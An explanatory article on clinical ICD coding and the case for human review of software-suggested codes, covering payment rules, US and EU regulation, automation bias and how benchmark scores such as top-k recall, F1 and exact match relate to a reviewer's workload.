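# Human review of machine-suggested diagnosis codes: the reasons for it and the evidence that it works

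## How diagnosis codes are assigned and where software comes in

Clinical coding translates the diagnoses in a patient's medical record into standard codes. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. According to *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features* by Otero Varela, Doktorchik and colleagues (2021), 117 countries use it. Hospitals send the codes to whoever pays for the care, and health authorities use them to count cases of disease. The work is slow and mistakes are common because a record can run to many pages and the classification can have tens of thousands of entries. Software can now read the record and propose codes, but in most hospitals that have it, a trained coder or a clinician still decides which codes to enter.

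### What a code looks like

Most countries use the tenth revision, ICD-10, and several have made their own versions. The US version is ICD-10-CM ("Clinical Modification"), which Taiwan also uses. It has had 74,879 codes since 1 October 2026, when 190 were added and 30 removed, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027 edition). The Norwegian version has a little over 20,000. The eleventh revision, in effect since 2022, has about 17,000 codes, which coders can combine to describe more than 1.6 million clinical situations.

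A code runs from the general to the specific. Its first three characters give the category, such as A00 for cholera. Later characters add the cause, the place in the body or the severity, so A00.0 is cholera from one strain of the bacterium. Some US codes need a seventh character for the stage of treatment. In S03.4xxA, the code for a sprained jaw, the "A" marks the first course of care and each "x" fills an empty place. A US code that lacks a required character is invalid.

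Neighbouring codes can be very hard to tell apart. Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, give the example of K14.8, "Other diseases of tongue", and K14.9, "Disease of tongue, unspecified". Under the US conventions, an "other" code applies when the doctor recorded a detail that has no specific code, and an "unspecified" code applies when the doctor did not record enough detail. A person or program choosing between them therefore has to check whether the record is missing detail.

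### One hospital stay, from notes to statistics

For example, a patient might come into a US hospital with influenza and pneumonia. During the stay, doctors and nurses write notes, and the laboratory and X-ray department add their results. When the patient leaves, a doctor writes a discharge summary covering why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, and the diagnoses.

The record then goes to the coder. *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) lists the four steps of the British standard as analyse, locate, assign and verify. The coder reads the documents and picks out the conditions, looks each one up in an alphabetical index, and checks the full entry in a second, structured list whose notes show which codes exclude each other and which must come first. A coder in Scotland codes about 60 cases a day, spending seven to eight minutes on each, and there is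 usually a backlog.

The records that coders work from are often poor. *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* (Santos, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 coders in Portugal. Two thirds named text copied and pasted from earlier notes as a frequent problem, about half named unexplained acronyms, and 98% thought that incomplete records harm the coding. These percentages are rough because only about 11% of the coders invited replied. The same faults affect any software that reads these records.

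One of the codes has to be the main diagnosis. In the US, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (CMS and NCHS, 2026) define this as the condition found, after investigation, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, and NCHS is the national statistics centre for health.) For this patient it could be J10.00, influenza with pneumonia of an unspecified type. Secondary diagnoses are the other conditions that needed assessment, treatment or tests, lengthened the stay or required more nursing. The coder leaves out an old illness that had no bearing on the stay.

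The definition of the main diagnosis varies by country. Of the 26 countries in the survey by Otero Varela and colleagues, 14 defined it as the reason for admission and 9 as the condition that used the most resources. A patient who is admitted with a broken hip and then spends three weeks in intensive care with pneumonia could therefore have the broken hip as the main diagnosis in one country and pneumonia in another. Room for secondary diagnoses also varied, with some national databases holding at most six diagnoses and others having no limit.

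Under the US guidelines, a code is based on the doctor's statement that the patient has the condition, and the coder may not infer a condition from test results. Suppose our patient's blood tests showed low sodium and the doctor prescribed treatment for it but never wrote down a diagnosis. The coder may not add the code, but can send the doctor a question, called a query, and wait for the answer. The rule for uncertain diagnoses depends on the setting. If a hospital inpatient's discharge summary lists "probable pneumonia", the coder enters pneumonia as if the doctor had confirmed it. If the same words appear in the record of an outpatient visit, the coder enters the symptoms instead.

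To set the payment, a program called a grouper then uses the codes and the patient's age, sex and destination on leaving to place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG). The grouper reads the main diagnosis and up to 24 secondary ones. CMS's *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRG)* describes these groups as classes of patients who are similar clinically and in the hospital resources they use. Medicare's system had 772 DRGs in 2026, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (revised 2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare.

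The secondary diagnoses can count for a lot. In CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), a case of simple pneumonia falls into one of three groups:

| Secondary diagnoses | Group |
|---|---|
| At least one major complication or comorbidity | 193 |
| At least one ordinary complication or comorbidity, none major | 194 |
| Neither | 195 |

Each group has a weight, which reflects how costly its patients are compared with the average. Medicare multiplies this weight by a base rate, which for 2026 was $6,753 for running costs and $524 for capital. A stay with a weight of 1 therefore brought in about $7,300 before adjustments such as those for local wages, and every extra 0.1 of weight added about $730. If the doctor's answer to the coder's query about the sodium adds a diagnosis that counts as a complication, the hospital may earn more for the same stay.

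The same codes then go into public statistics, so a wrong code can do damage even where no money depends on it. In Scotland, the codes feed a national dataset of hospital stays that planners and epidemiologists use. Portugal stopped paying its hospitals mainly by DRG in 2024, but Santos and colleagues still consider coded hospital stays the country's best information on illness.

### Assigning codes and forecasting diagnoses

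Researchers use "diagnosis-code prediction" for two tasks. In the first, the patient's stay is over and the doctors have already made the diagnoses. The software reads the record and predicts which codes a good coder would enter.

In the second task, the software forecasts diagnoses that the patient may have or develop. Earlier examples, cited in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), include *Doctor AI*, a neural network that predicts clinical events, and *Foresight*, which models patients' timelines. A recent example is *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026). In one of its set-ups, the language model GPT-5 receives a patient's history up to a certain date, can search the web, and must list every ICD-10-CM code that might plausibly appear at the next admission, ranked by likelihood. Under a separate instruction, a model must explain a finished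 forecast without claiming that the future diagnosis is known.

Software that codes a finished stay and software that forecasts diagnoses both produce a ranked list of ICD codes, which researchers can score with the same accuracy measures. The errors, however, have little in common. A wrong code for a finished stay leads to a wrong bill or a false entry in a register, and a careful reader can find the mistake by checking the record. A wrong forecast may send a doctor looking for a disease the patient does not have, or draw attention away from one the patient does have, and nobody can look up the right answer at the time. Reviewers can judge an assigned code by whether the record supports it, but to review a forecast they have to decide whether the patient needs a test or a treatment, which is a medical judgement that a coder should not make.

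If a patient's sodium is low, a program that reads laboratory results may well suggest a sodium disorder, and the suggestion may be medically correct. But the code is still wrong for the bill until the doctor has made the diagnosis, so a good reviewer queries the doctor.

### From rules to language models

Work on automatic coding goes back to about 1970. For decades, most programs used hand-written rules that matched words and phrases in the record to codes. Such rules are usually right when they find a match, as Dong and colleagues note, but they miss a great deal and are hard to write for tens of thousands of codes. Researchers added statistical classifiers and then, from about 2017, neural networks that learn the link between text and codes from large numbers of records that people have already coded. The usual set-up treats coding as a multiple-choice question with many right answers.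 *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) describes notes that carry dozens of codes out of thousands of possible ones. The networks reproduce the habits and mistakes of the coders whose work they learn from, and they do badly on codes that are rare or absent in those records. Many use only the discharge summary, while most of the Portuguese coders also read the daily notes and surgical reports.

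Large language models came next, and the first general chat models did poorly at coding. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the size of the code list and the lack of local clinical text to train on. Developers have since trained language models on code definitions and real notes, and have built agents that work through the task in several steps and can use tools. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) examines such agents and still recommends that a human expert review every code before anyone uses the output.

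### Three ways of using the output

A typical coding network gives every code it covers a score for a given record. The hospital or the vendor decides separately how to use the scores, and the same model can be used in any of three arrangements. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

With **suggestions**, the software shows a short list of codes, and none takes effect until someone selects it. The Norwegian tool Easy-ICD, for example, offers five to seven codes for a note, five from a language model and the rest from a component that compares the note's wording with the code descriptions. The user picks one or more, or looks up a different code. Some tools give the coder more control. University of Glasgow's *Human AI collaborative clinical coding* describes CliniCoCo, a system developed with records from two Chinese hospitals, in which coders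 can adjust the threshold for the software's proposals and see a heat map as a visual aid when deciding.

A **pre-filled code** is already in the form when the reviewer opens it, and it stays there unless the reviewer removes it. The reviewer still has the final say, but if they are in a hurry and leave a wrong pre-filled code in place, it goes on the bill. A wrong suggestion stays off the bill unless the reviewer clicks on it. Both arrangements count as computer-assisted coding, and both are open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

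In **autonomous coding**, the software finalises the codes for some cases without a person checking each one. People decide beforehand which kinds of case the software may handle alone and what level of confidence it must reach, and they may audit a sample afterwards. Cases outside these limits go to a coder as usual.

The reviewer also differs by country, so the phrase "clinician review" can mislead. In the US and Britain, coding is an occupation with its own training, and the reviewer is normally a coder who has never met the patient. In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do the coding and medical secretaries check it. Portugal allows only doctors with special training to code. Most do it part-time, for a median of eight hours a week in the survey, and 68% of them code at the hospital where they practise.

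China has had two systems side by side. In one, the treating clinicians choose the codes and coders audit them; in the other, coders choose the codes from the clinicians' written diagnoses. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* (2020) rates the first as faster and the second as more accurate. In Thailand, certified coders are supposed to do the coding, but *A qualitative study of DRG coding practice in hospitals* (2011) found hospitals without any, including one where a ward nurse did it in her free time for no extra pay.

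A treating doctor who reviews suggested codes may remember things about the patient that were never recorded, but may not know the rule on "probable" diagnoses. A professional coder knows the rule but has only the record to work from. A finding about one kind of reviewer may therefore not apply to the other.

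## Reasons and rules for leaving the final code to a person

The six main arguments for having a person decide the final code support different kinds of checking. Some are reasons for a coder to read every record, while for others a doctor who answers queries or an auditor who checks samples would be enough.

### A code reports a clinician's diagnosis

A diagnosis code on a US claim means that a clinician has diagnosed the condition. That clinician must be a "provider", which CMS and NCHS define as a doctor or other qualified practitioner who is legally accountable for establishing the diagnosis. Software does not meet this definition, even if it interprets blood tests accurately.

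An abnormal test result alone does not justify a code for a hospital inpatient. Other staff may document certain details. For example, a dietitian often records the body mass index, and a nurse often records the stage of a pressure ulcer. But the provider must still have diagnosed the obesity or the ulcer.

Sometimes the code depends on a single word. Some doctors write "urosepsis", which can mean anything from a urinary infection to a life-threatening reaction to one. The guidelines give it no default code and do not allow coders to treat it as sepsis, so the coder must ask the doctor. A program that matches words to codes could easily choose sepsis. For an inpatient, coders can code "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia, but they cannot code "probable HIV" as HIV. A doctor's statement that the patient is HIV-positive is enough, even without a test result in the record.

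This argument is a sound reason not to code from test results alone, but it does not show that a coder has to check every code that comes from a doctor's own words. A coder cannot diagnose the patient either. Once a doctor has written "type 2 diabetes", the remaining work is to find the statement and code it properly, and a program may do that as well as a person. The guidelines also require some inferences that the doctor never wrote down. If the index links two conditions by the word "with", as it does diabetes and chronic kidney disease, the coder treats them as related unless they are clearly documented as unrelated. A program can apply that rule too.

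### Records with gaps and contradictions

The record itself may be wrong. A discharge summary may list pneumonia when a later note has ruled it out, or the surgeon may record the left knee and the nurse the right. When documents conflict, the coder has to query the provider.

Timing and cause also make coding difficult. US hospitals must mark most diagnoses on an inpatient claim as present on admission or not, with separate marks for cases where the record is unclear or the provider cannot tell. For a pressure ulcer, the mark shows whether the patient arrived with it or developed it in the hospital. A problem that follows an operation counts as a complication only if the record supports a causal link and shows that the problem was clinically significant.

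A coder reviewing the software's output has the same record the software had. If nobody wrote down that the patient fell on the ward, neither can detect the fall, though a treating doctor might know about it. The coder can still notice that something is odd and ask about it.

Software can also flag a contradiction and draft the query, but a clinician still has to answer it. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), the professional body for US coders, issued joint guidance on queries in 2022 with the association for clinical documentation specialists. A query, including one generated by software, must not steer the doctor towards a particular answer or mention the effect on payment. Without that rule, a program could get round the ban on coding from test results by asking a busy doctor to click "yes" to a diagnosis.

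### Rare and new codes

Models that learn from past records do worst on codes that rarely appear in those records. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, give some idea of how much training can help. They trained Llama 3-70B, an open language model from Meta, on artificial patient notes paired with codes. Its F1 score for exact ICD-10-CM codes rose from 0.18 to 0.70. (F1 combines the share of proposed codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model proposes, and a perfect score is 1.) The model scored 0.86 when it only had to find the right broad category.

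A language model also wrote the test notes behind these numbers and picked the codes that counted as correct, and experts checked only a subset, so real records could be harder. However, Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026.

Human coders are also less accurate than one might expect. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which coders' accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, with a median near 80% in some settings. A reviewer who is weak on rare codes will not reliably catch a model's mistakes on them.

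New codes are a separate problem because a network trained on last year's records has no examples of them. The codes that took effect on 1 October 2026 include Z86.17, for a history of infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, and two codes for low blood sugar after weight-loss and other surgery, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026). The network will pick an older code for these cases, and may do so with high confidence, because the records look like thousands that coders used to code that way. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to its coders would miss these errors.

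Tools that look up codes in the current list should reduce the problem, and Cook and colleagues report large gains from such tools in earlier work, mainly on narrow tasks. This argument is therefore the most likely to weaken as software improves. For now it is a good reason to check particular cases, such as every case that involves a changed code, which a hospital could have coders check for a few months after each update.

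### Errors that repeat

A program that misreads a phrase will probably do so every time the phrase comes up, whereas a tired coder who misreads a note usually makes a mistake that affects one patient. Suppose a hospital has 30,000 Medicare stays a year, the phrase appears in 2% of them, and each wrong code adds 0.1 to the payment weight. At roughly $730 for each 0.1, the hospital would send out 600 wrong bills a year and collect about $438,000 too much.

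Checking case by case may not be the best remedy, though. Each coder sees the phrase only now and then, and the suggestion looks plausible each time. Because models are trained on coders' past work, the coder may even share the misreading. An auditor who compares the hospital's code counts before and after the software arrived is more likely to notice the jump.

Sampling also works if the error is common. If an error affects a share p of stays, a random sample of n stays has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one example. For an error in 2% of stays, a sample of 150 gives a chance of about 95%. For an error in one stay in a thousand, the same sample gives a chance of only 14%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 stays to reach 95%. Finding the error also depends on the auditor recognising it in the sample.

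One advantage of repeated errors is that a single correction to the program can fix all later cases, which is much easier than retraining a whole department of coders.

### Who answers for the claim

A program cannot pay a fine, lose a licence or explain its reasons to an investigator, so a person or organisation has to answer for the codes. AHIMA includes human review in its definition of computer-assisted coding, which it described in 2004 as software that generates codes from clinical documentation "for review, validation, and use". Software that sends its codes straight to the payer does not meet this definition. AHIMA also advises that coders validate the suggestions against the record.

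AHIMA represents coders, so it has an interest in keeping them in the process. But it also approves the official US coding guidelines, together with the American Hospital Association and two federal agencies. US law requires hospitals to follow those guidelines whether a person or a program picks the codes.

The False Claims Act is the main law on false bills to the US government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, or causes someone else to submit one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the pharmacy operator SuperValu, that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. A hospital therefore cannot defend itself with a reading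 of the rules that its lawyers thought of later.

An honest coding mistake does not break this law. But a hospital can hardly claim ignorance if it goes on billing after its own audits show that its software keeps adding diagnoses the records do not support. The phrase "causes someone else to submit" could also apply to the software's vendor. A separate rule requires hospitals to return Medicare overpayments within 60 days of identifying them. An investigation can pause that deadline for up to 180 days, and the rule covers overpayments going back six years. A hospital that discovered such a repeated error would therefore have to trace the old cases as well as fix the software.

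The Act does not require a person to check each code, and the hospital is liable with or without a reviewer. Review can help the hospital find errors and show that it took care, but not if the coder clicks "accept" without reading the record. Accountability therefore requires an organisation that can be sued and that knows how well its software works, but not a reviewer for every case.

### Payment that rewards extra codes

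Hospitals often earn more when they report more secondary diagnoses, as with the three payment groups for pneumonia. A vendor that sells software by promising extra revenue has a reason to propose higher-paying codes on weak evidence and little reason to look for codes to remove. Models trained on old bills may also have learned any over-coding in them.

CMS and NCHS note that some doctors' final summaries list resolved conditions from earlier admissions, which do not belong on the bill. A program that correctly recognised every disease named in the text would therefore still over-code. Somebody has to judge whether an old ulcer or childhood asthma, for example, had any bearing on the current stay.

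Human review has a weakness, because the reviewer usually works for the hospital that gets the money. Suggestions also encourage coders to add codes, and unless the software flags unsupported codes too, nothing prompts them to remove any. The worry about over-coding has some basis, since US prosecutors have brought cases over diagnoses that the records did not support. But a rise in codes does not prove abuse, because coders working without the software also miss real diagnoses. A check by the payer or an outside auditor protects better against over-coding than one by the hospital's own staff, unless those staff can reject a lucrative code without getting into trouble.

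### US rules on medical software

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, however, the law has exempted some decision-support software. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on 6 January 2026 and again, in the version now in force, on 29 January. It is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to be exempt:

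1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

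The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients' data they used. It also recommends that the software show the user any missing or unexpected data in the case at hand. The agency gives automation bias as a reason, since it can lead a professional to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission).

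Urgency makes this worse, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA made the same point in 2022 under the third criterion, and that the agency has still not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

The fourth criterion looks like a ready-made standard for coding software. A coder can review the basis for a suggested code if the software shows the sentence it came from, but not if it shows only the code and a confidence score. However, software can suggest the correct code and still point to the wrong place in the note, as the model that Cook and colleagues trained sometimes did. That model had to name the supporting passage for each diagnosis code, and its F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when both the code and the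 passage had to be right.

Legally, though, billing software does not have to meet this test, because it falls under a different exclusion that does not depend on whether anybody can review the output. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, quotes the provision, which covers software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", including claims and billing information. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes apps that determine "billing codes like ICD-9", the predecessor of ICD-10. Such software is excluded because it is not intended for diagnosing or treating anyone.

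The deciding factor is therefore the software's purpose. If a program tells a doctor that a current patient probably has a sodium disorder, it is supporting a diagnosis, and its developer has to check it against the four criteria. A coder's review is unlikely to satisfy them, because the FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to administer health care. If a product both suggests codes and supports diagnosis, one part can be a device and another not.

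### European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, laws that allow such decisions and explicit consent, with tighter conditions for health data. European data protection authorities have said that the article still applies if the human check is only a token one, and that the person checking must have the authority and competence to change the result.

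Most hospital coding probably falls outside Article 22 because the code determines what the hospital is paid and how the stay is recorded in statistics, but has no comparable effect on the patient. This could change if someone used the code to make a decision about the patient, such as refusing insurance. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, assigning a code automatically might be an automated decision if an insurer relied heavily on the code.

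The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly, and Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

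These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

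Ordinary coding software will probably not be covered even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public health care, setting prices for health insurance and triaging emergency patients, but not coding finished stays for bills or statistics. Software that forecasts a patient's diagnoses is more likely to be covered, because it may be a medical device. No general law on AI or medical devices in the US or the EU, therefore, requires a hospital to have coders check every suggestion. A hospital that does so is mostly acting on its own policy, professional advice and fear of liability.

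### The objection that review shifts the blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on such checks in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found two faults. First, people often cannot do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty software, because vendors and agencies can point to the person who had the final say. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

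This could happen in coding. A hospital might buy software to work through its backlog and expect its coders to handle more cases. Coders in Scotland already have only seven to eight minutes for each case. With less time, the hospital's coders would accept most suggestions after a glance, without reading the record. If an auditor then found a false diagnosis, the vendor could say that its product only makes suggestions, and the hospital could say that a trained coder approved the code.

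Green's argument seems weaker for diagnosis coding because much of the evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a coder can check a suggested code against the record or ask the doctor. Coding is also rarely as urgent as emergency medicine, although a manager's daily target can create similar pressure.

Under the False Claims Act, a hospital cannot escape liability for its bills just by naming the coder who approved them, but the coder can still be disciplined or dismissed. Article 14 of the AI Act lists automation bias as a danger, but Green's first point still applies, because being aware of a bias does not make it go away.

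Perhaps the most important reply is that removing the reviewer would not make the software any better. Green proposes requirements for the institution rather than removal of the reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, the institution would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

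Coding is unusually well suited to testing whether reviewers catch a machine's errors. Before buying the software, a hospital could take records whose codes experts had already agreed on, add some wrong code suggestions, leave out some correct ones, and have its own coders review the cases at their normal pace. The hospital would then know how many of the errors its coders catch, how many correct codes they wrongly reject, and how much time they need to review the codes properly.

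## Benchmark tests: what top-k recall and precision measure

Most published accuracy figures come from simpler tests that don't involve reviewers. Researchers take stays that a hospital has already coded, give the software the notes without the codes, and count how many of the codes it predicts. The hospital's original codes usually serve as the reference standard, meaning they are treated as correct. These benchmark tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they score only the software's list of codes, so readers have to work out what a score would mean for a reviewer.

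### One patient with eight codes

Suppose a patient has 8 correct codes, and 6 of them are among the 10 codes that the software ranks highest. Recall at k is the share of the patient's correct codes that appear in the top-k list, and precision at k is the share of the list that is correct. If c is the number of correct codes, k the length of the list and h the number of correct codes on the list, then:

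- recall at k = h / c, here 6/8 = 0.75
- precision at k = h / k, here 6/10 = 0.60

Now suppose the software shows only its first 5 codes, and 4 of those are correct. Recall falls to 4/8 = 0.50 and precision rises to 4/5 = 0.80. Each measure also has a maximum that better software cannot raise. Five codes can cover at most 5 of the 8 correct codes, so recall at 5 cannot exceed 0.625 for this patient. A list of 10 must contain at least 2 wrong codes, so precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.80.

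The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2h / (k + c)

It is low if either measure is low, so a program cannot get a good score by listing every code it knows or by listing only the one it is surest of. For a reviewer, the two lists mean the following work:

| | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes to accept | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong codes to reject | 1 | 4 |
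| Correct codes to find unaided | 4 | 2 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

F1 treats a missing code and a wrong code as equally bad, but a coder might not. A program that listed only 4 codes for this patient, all correct, would have an F1 of 0.67, the same as the top-10 list. The coder would have nothing to reject but would have to find 4 codes by reading the record. With the top-10 list, the coder would have to reject 4 codes and find 2.

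### Averages over many patients

A test covers thousands of patients, and researchers average the results in different ways. For a micro average, they pool all the decisions and calculate micro precision as TP / (TP + FP) and micro recall as TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of correct predictions in the whole test, FP is the number of wrong ones, and FN is the number of correct codes that the software missed. For a macro average, they score each code separately and take the mean, so a code assigned to two patients counts as much as one assigned to two thousand.

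Micro and macro recall can differ greatly. Suppose a test has only two codes. High blood pressure applies to 100 patients, and the software finds it in 90. A rare metabolic disease applies to 2 patients, and the software misses both. Micro recall is 90/102, or 0.88, while macro recall is the mean of 0.90 and 0, or 0.45.

Some researchers instead calculate a score for each patient and average the scores. The strictest measure, exact match, is the share of patients whose predicted codes include every correct code and no others.

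### From a good score to a final set of codes

Software can score well and still make too many errors for its codes to be billed without review. If each of a patient's 8 codes has a 0.95 probability of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 8 are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%. About one patient in three would then have at least one error. To get all 8 right for 95% of patients, the software would need to get each code right 99.4% of the time.

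Real errors are not independent, since a confusing record tends to produce several at once. The share of patients with a perfect set of codes would be 95% if errors always occurred together and 60% if they never did. The calculation also leaves out extra codes that do not belong on the bill.

Actual exact-match rates are far lower. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*, an online leaderboard, gives results from a 2023 replication study of older networks. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. The best network, PLM-ICD, had a micro-F1 of 0.585 but matched the full set of codes exactly for only 0.4% of stays. A single missing smoking code counts as a failure, so the failure rate overstates how often the bill would be wrong. But exact match also ignores the order of the codes. For the patient with the broken hip and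 pneumonia, a program could pass the test by listing all the right codes, yet change the payment group by putting the wrong one first.

### The length of the list and the reviewer's time

A longer list never lowers recall, but the extra codes are increasingly likely to be wrong. On HyperAI's leaderboard, PLM-ICD has a precision of 0.699 for its top 8 codes and 0.550 for its top 15, so on average about 5.6 of the first 8 are correct and about 8.3 of the first 15. Of the seven extra codes, about 2.7 (38%) would be correct, and a reviewer would have to reject the other 4.3.

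Whether that is worth it depends on how long each task takes. Suppose judging a suggestion takes t seconds and finding a missing code unaided takes s seconds. Adding an entry to the list then adds t seconds of work and saves s seconds if the entry is right. If the probability that it is right is q, the entry saves time on average when q is greater than t/s. If judging takes 10 seconds and finding takes 60, an entry is worth showing when it has more than a one-in-six chance of being right, a threshold that entries 9 to 15 easily meet. If judging takes 30 seconds because the coder has to look up the passage in the record, the chance must be above one half, and entries 9 to 15 don't meet that threshold.

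This rule overstates the value of long lists because it assumes that the reviewer rejects every wrong code and counts the full search time as saved even if the coder has to read the whole record anyway. Total review time is also limited. At 10 seconds each, 15 suggestions take two and a half minutes, about a third of the time a Scottish coder has for a case.

No fixed list length suits every patient, because one may have 3 codes and another 30. Researchers sometimes set k to each patient's true number of codes, which makes precision and recall equal, but a hospital does not know that number beforehand. A vendor can instead show every code above a confidence threshold, so that the length varies by patient.

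The length of the list matters much less if a program reads it. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 language models by giving each one a short clinical phrase and the results of a code search, then asking it to pick one code. The codes came from a classification for primary care with about 1,300 categories, so the task was much easier than coding a hospital stay. Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4.5 scored 0.86 with 10 results to choose from and 0.87 with 100. One very small model fell from 0.51 to 0.13 with the longer list.

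### "Top-k recall" in papers that forecast diagnoses

*Doctor AI* (2016), the early forecasting network, ranked the diagnoses that might come up at a patient's next visit, and its recall at 30 reached 79%. The paper uses the ordinary definition of recall, hits divided by the number of correct codes, and compares the ranked list to the diagnoses a doctor considers before settling on one.

Other forecasting papers divide the hits by k or by the number of correct codes, whichever is smaller, so a list too short to hold every correct code can still get a full score. Our patient's top-5 score would rise from 4/8, or 0.50, to 4/5, or 0.80, for the same five codes. A looser measure, the hit rate, gives a full score if the list contains at least one correct code. Some papers also forecast broad groups of diseases, which are easier to predict than full codes. A top-k recall figure is therefore hard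 to interpret unless the paper also gives k, the divisor and the set of codes.

A forecasting score is not comparable with a coding score, even when both use identical definitions. Nothing in today's record shows that a patient will break a leg next March, so even an excellent forecaster will miss that code. But a patient with diabetes will probably have the diabetes code again at the next visit, and a forecaster gets credit for repeating it.

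### Recent scores on full code sets

Many papers test only the 50 most common codes. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) calls this an oversimplification, and test results support that criticism. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), PLM-ICD's micro-F1 on MIMIC-IV was 0.735 for the top 50 codes and 0.596 for the full set. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.683 to 0.237.

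*CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) reports one of the best recent results for a network built for coding. The network adds synonyms and abbreviations to each code's description and learns which codes tend to occur together. On 26,096 codes from MIMIC-IV, it had a micro-F1 of 0.600 and a precision at 8 of 0.723, so nearly 6 of its first 8 codes were right on average. But stays in MIMIC-IV have about 16 codes on average, so a reviewer given those 8 suggestions would still have to find about 10 codes unaided.

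The same network has a micro-AUC of 0.997, which means that a randomly chosen correct code has a 99.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. But nearly all of the 26,096 codes are wrong for any one patient, and most are obviously wrong. If 0.3% of them outrank a correct code, about 78 wrong codes are ahead of it. One can therefore infer very little from the AUC about the first 10 entries, which are the ones a reviewer sees.

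General language models do badly at this task when they are only prompted. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the discharge summaries and asked for all the codes. The best micro-F1 from any of their prompts was 0.03, partly because the model wrote invalid codes or did not follow the required format. Training it on summaries paired with their codes raised the score to 0.52, and a further round of training with a reward based on the F1 of each answer raised it to 0.586. An extra stage that concentrated on codes the model kept missing added almost nothing. A small language model can nearly match PLM-ICD, but only after training on the same hospital's records.

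Larger models have higher baseline scores. In *LearnActCoder* (2026), GPT-5 had an F1 of about 0.41 on 500 MIMIC-IV summaries before the system added its memory of past mistakes. But a model can understand the diagnosis and still write the wrong code. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated clinician who had the official descriptions of the correct codes. Its F1 was still only 0.44 on a list of about 70,000 codes, because it often turned a correct description into a neighbouring code.

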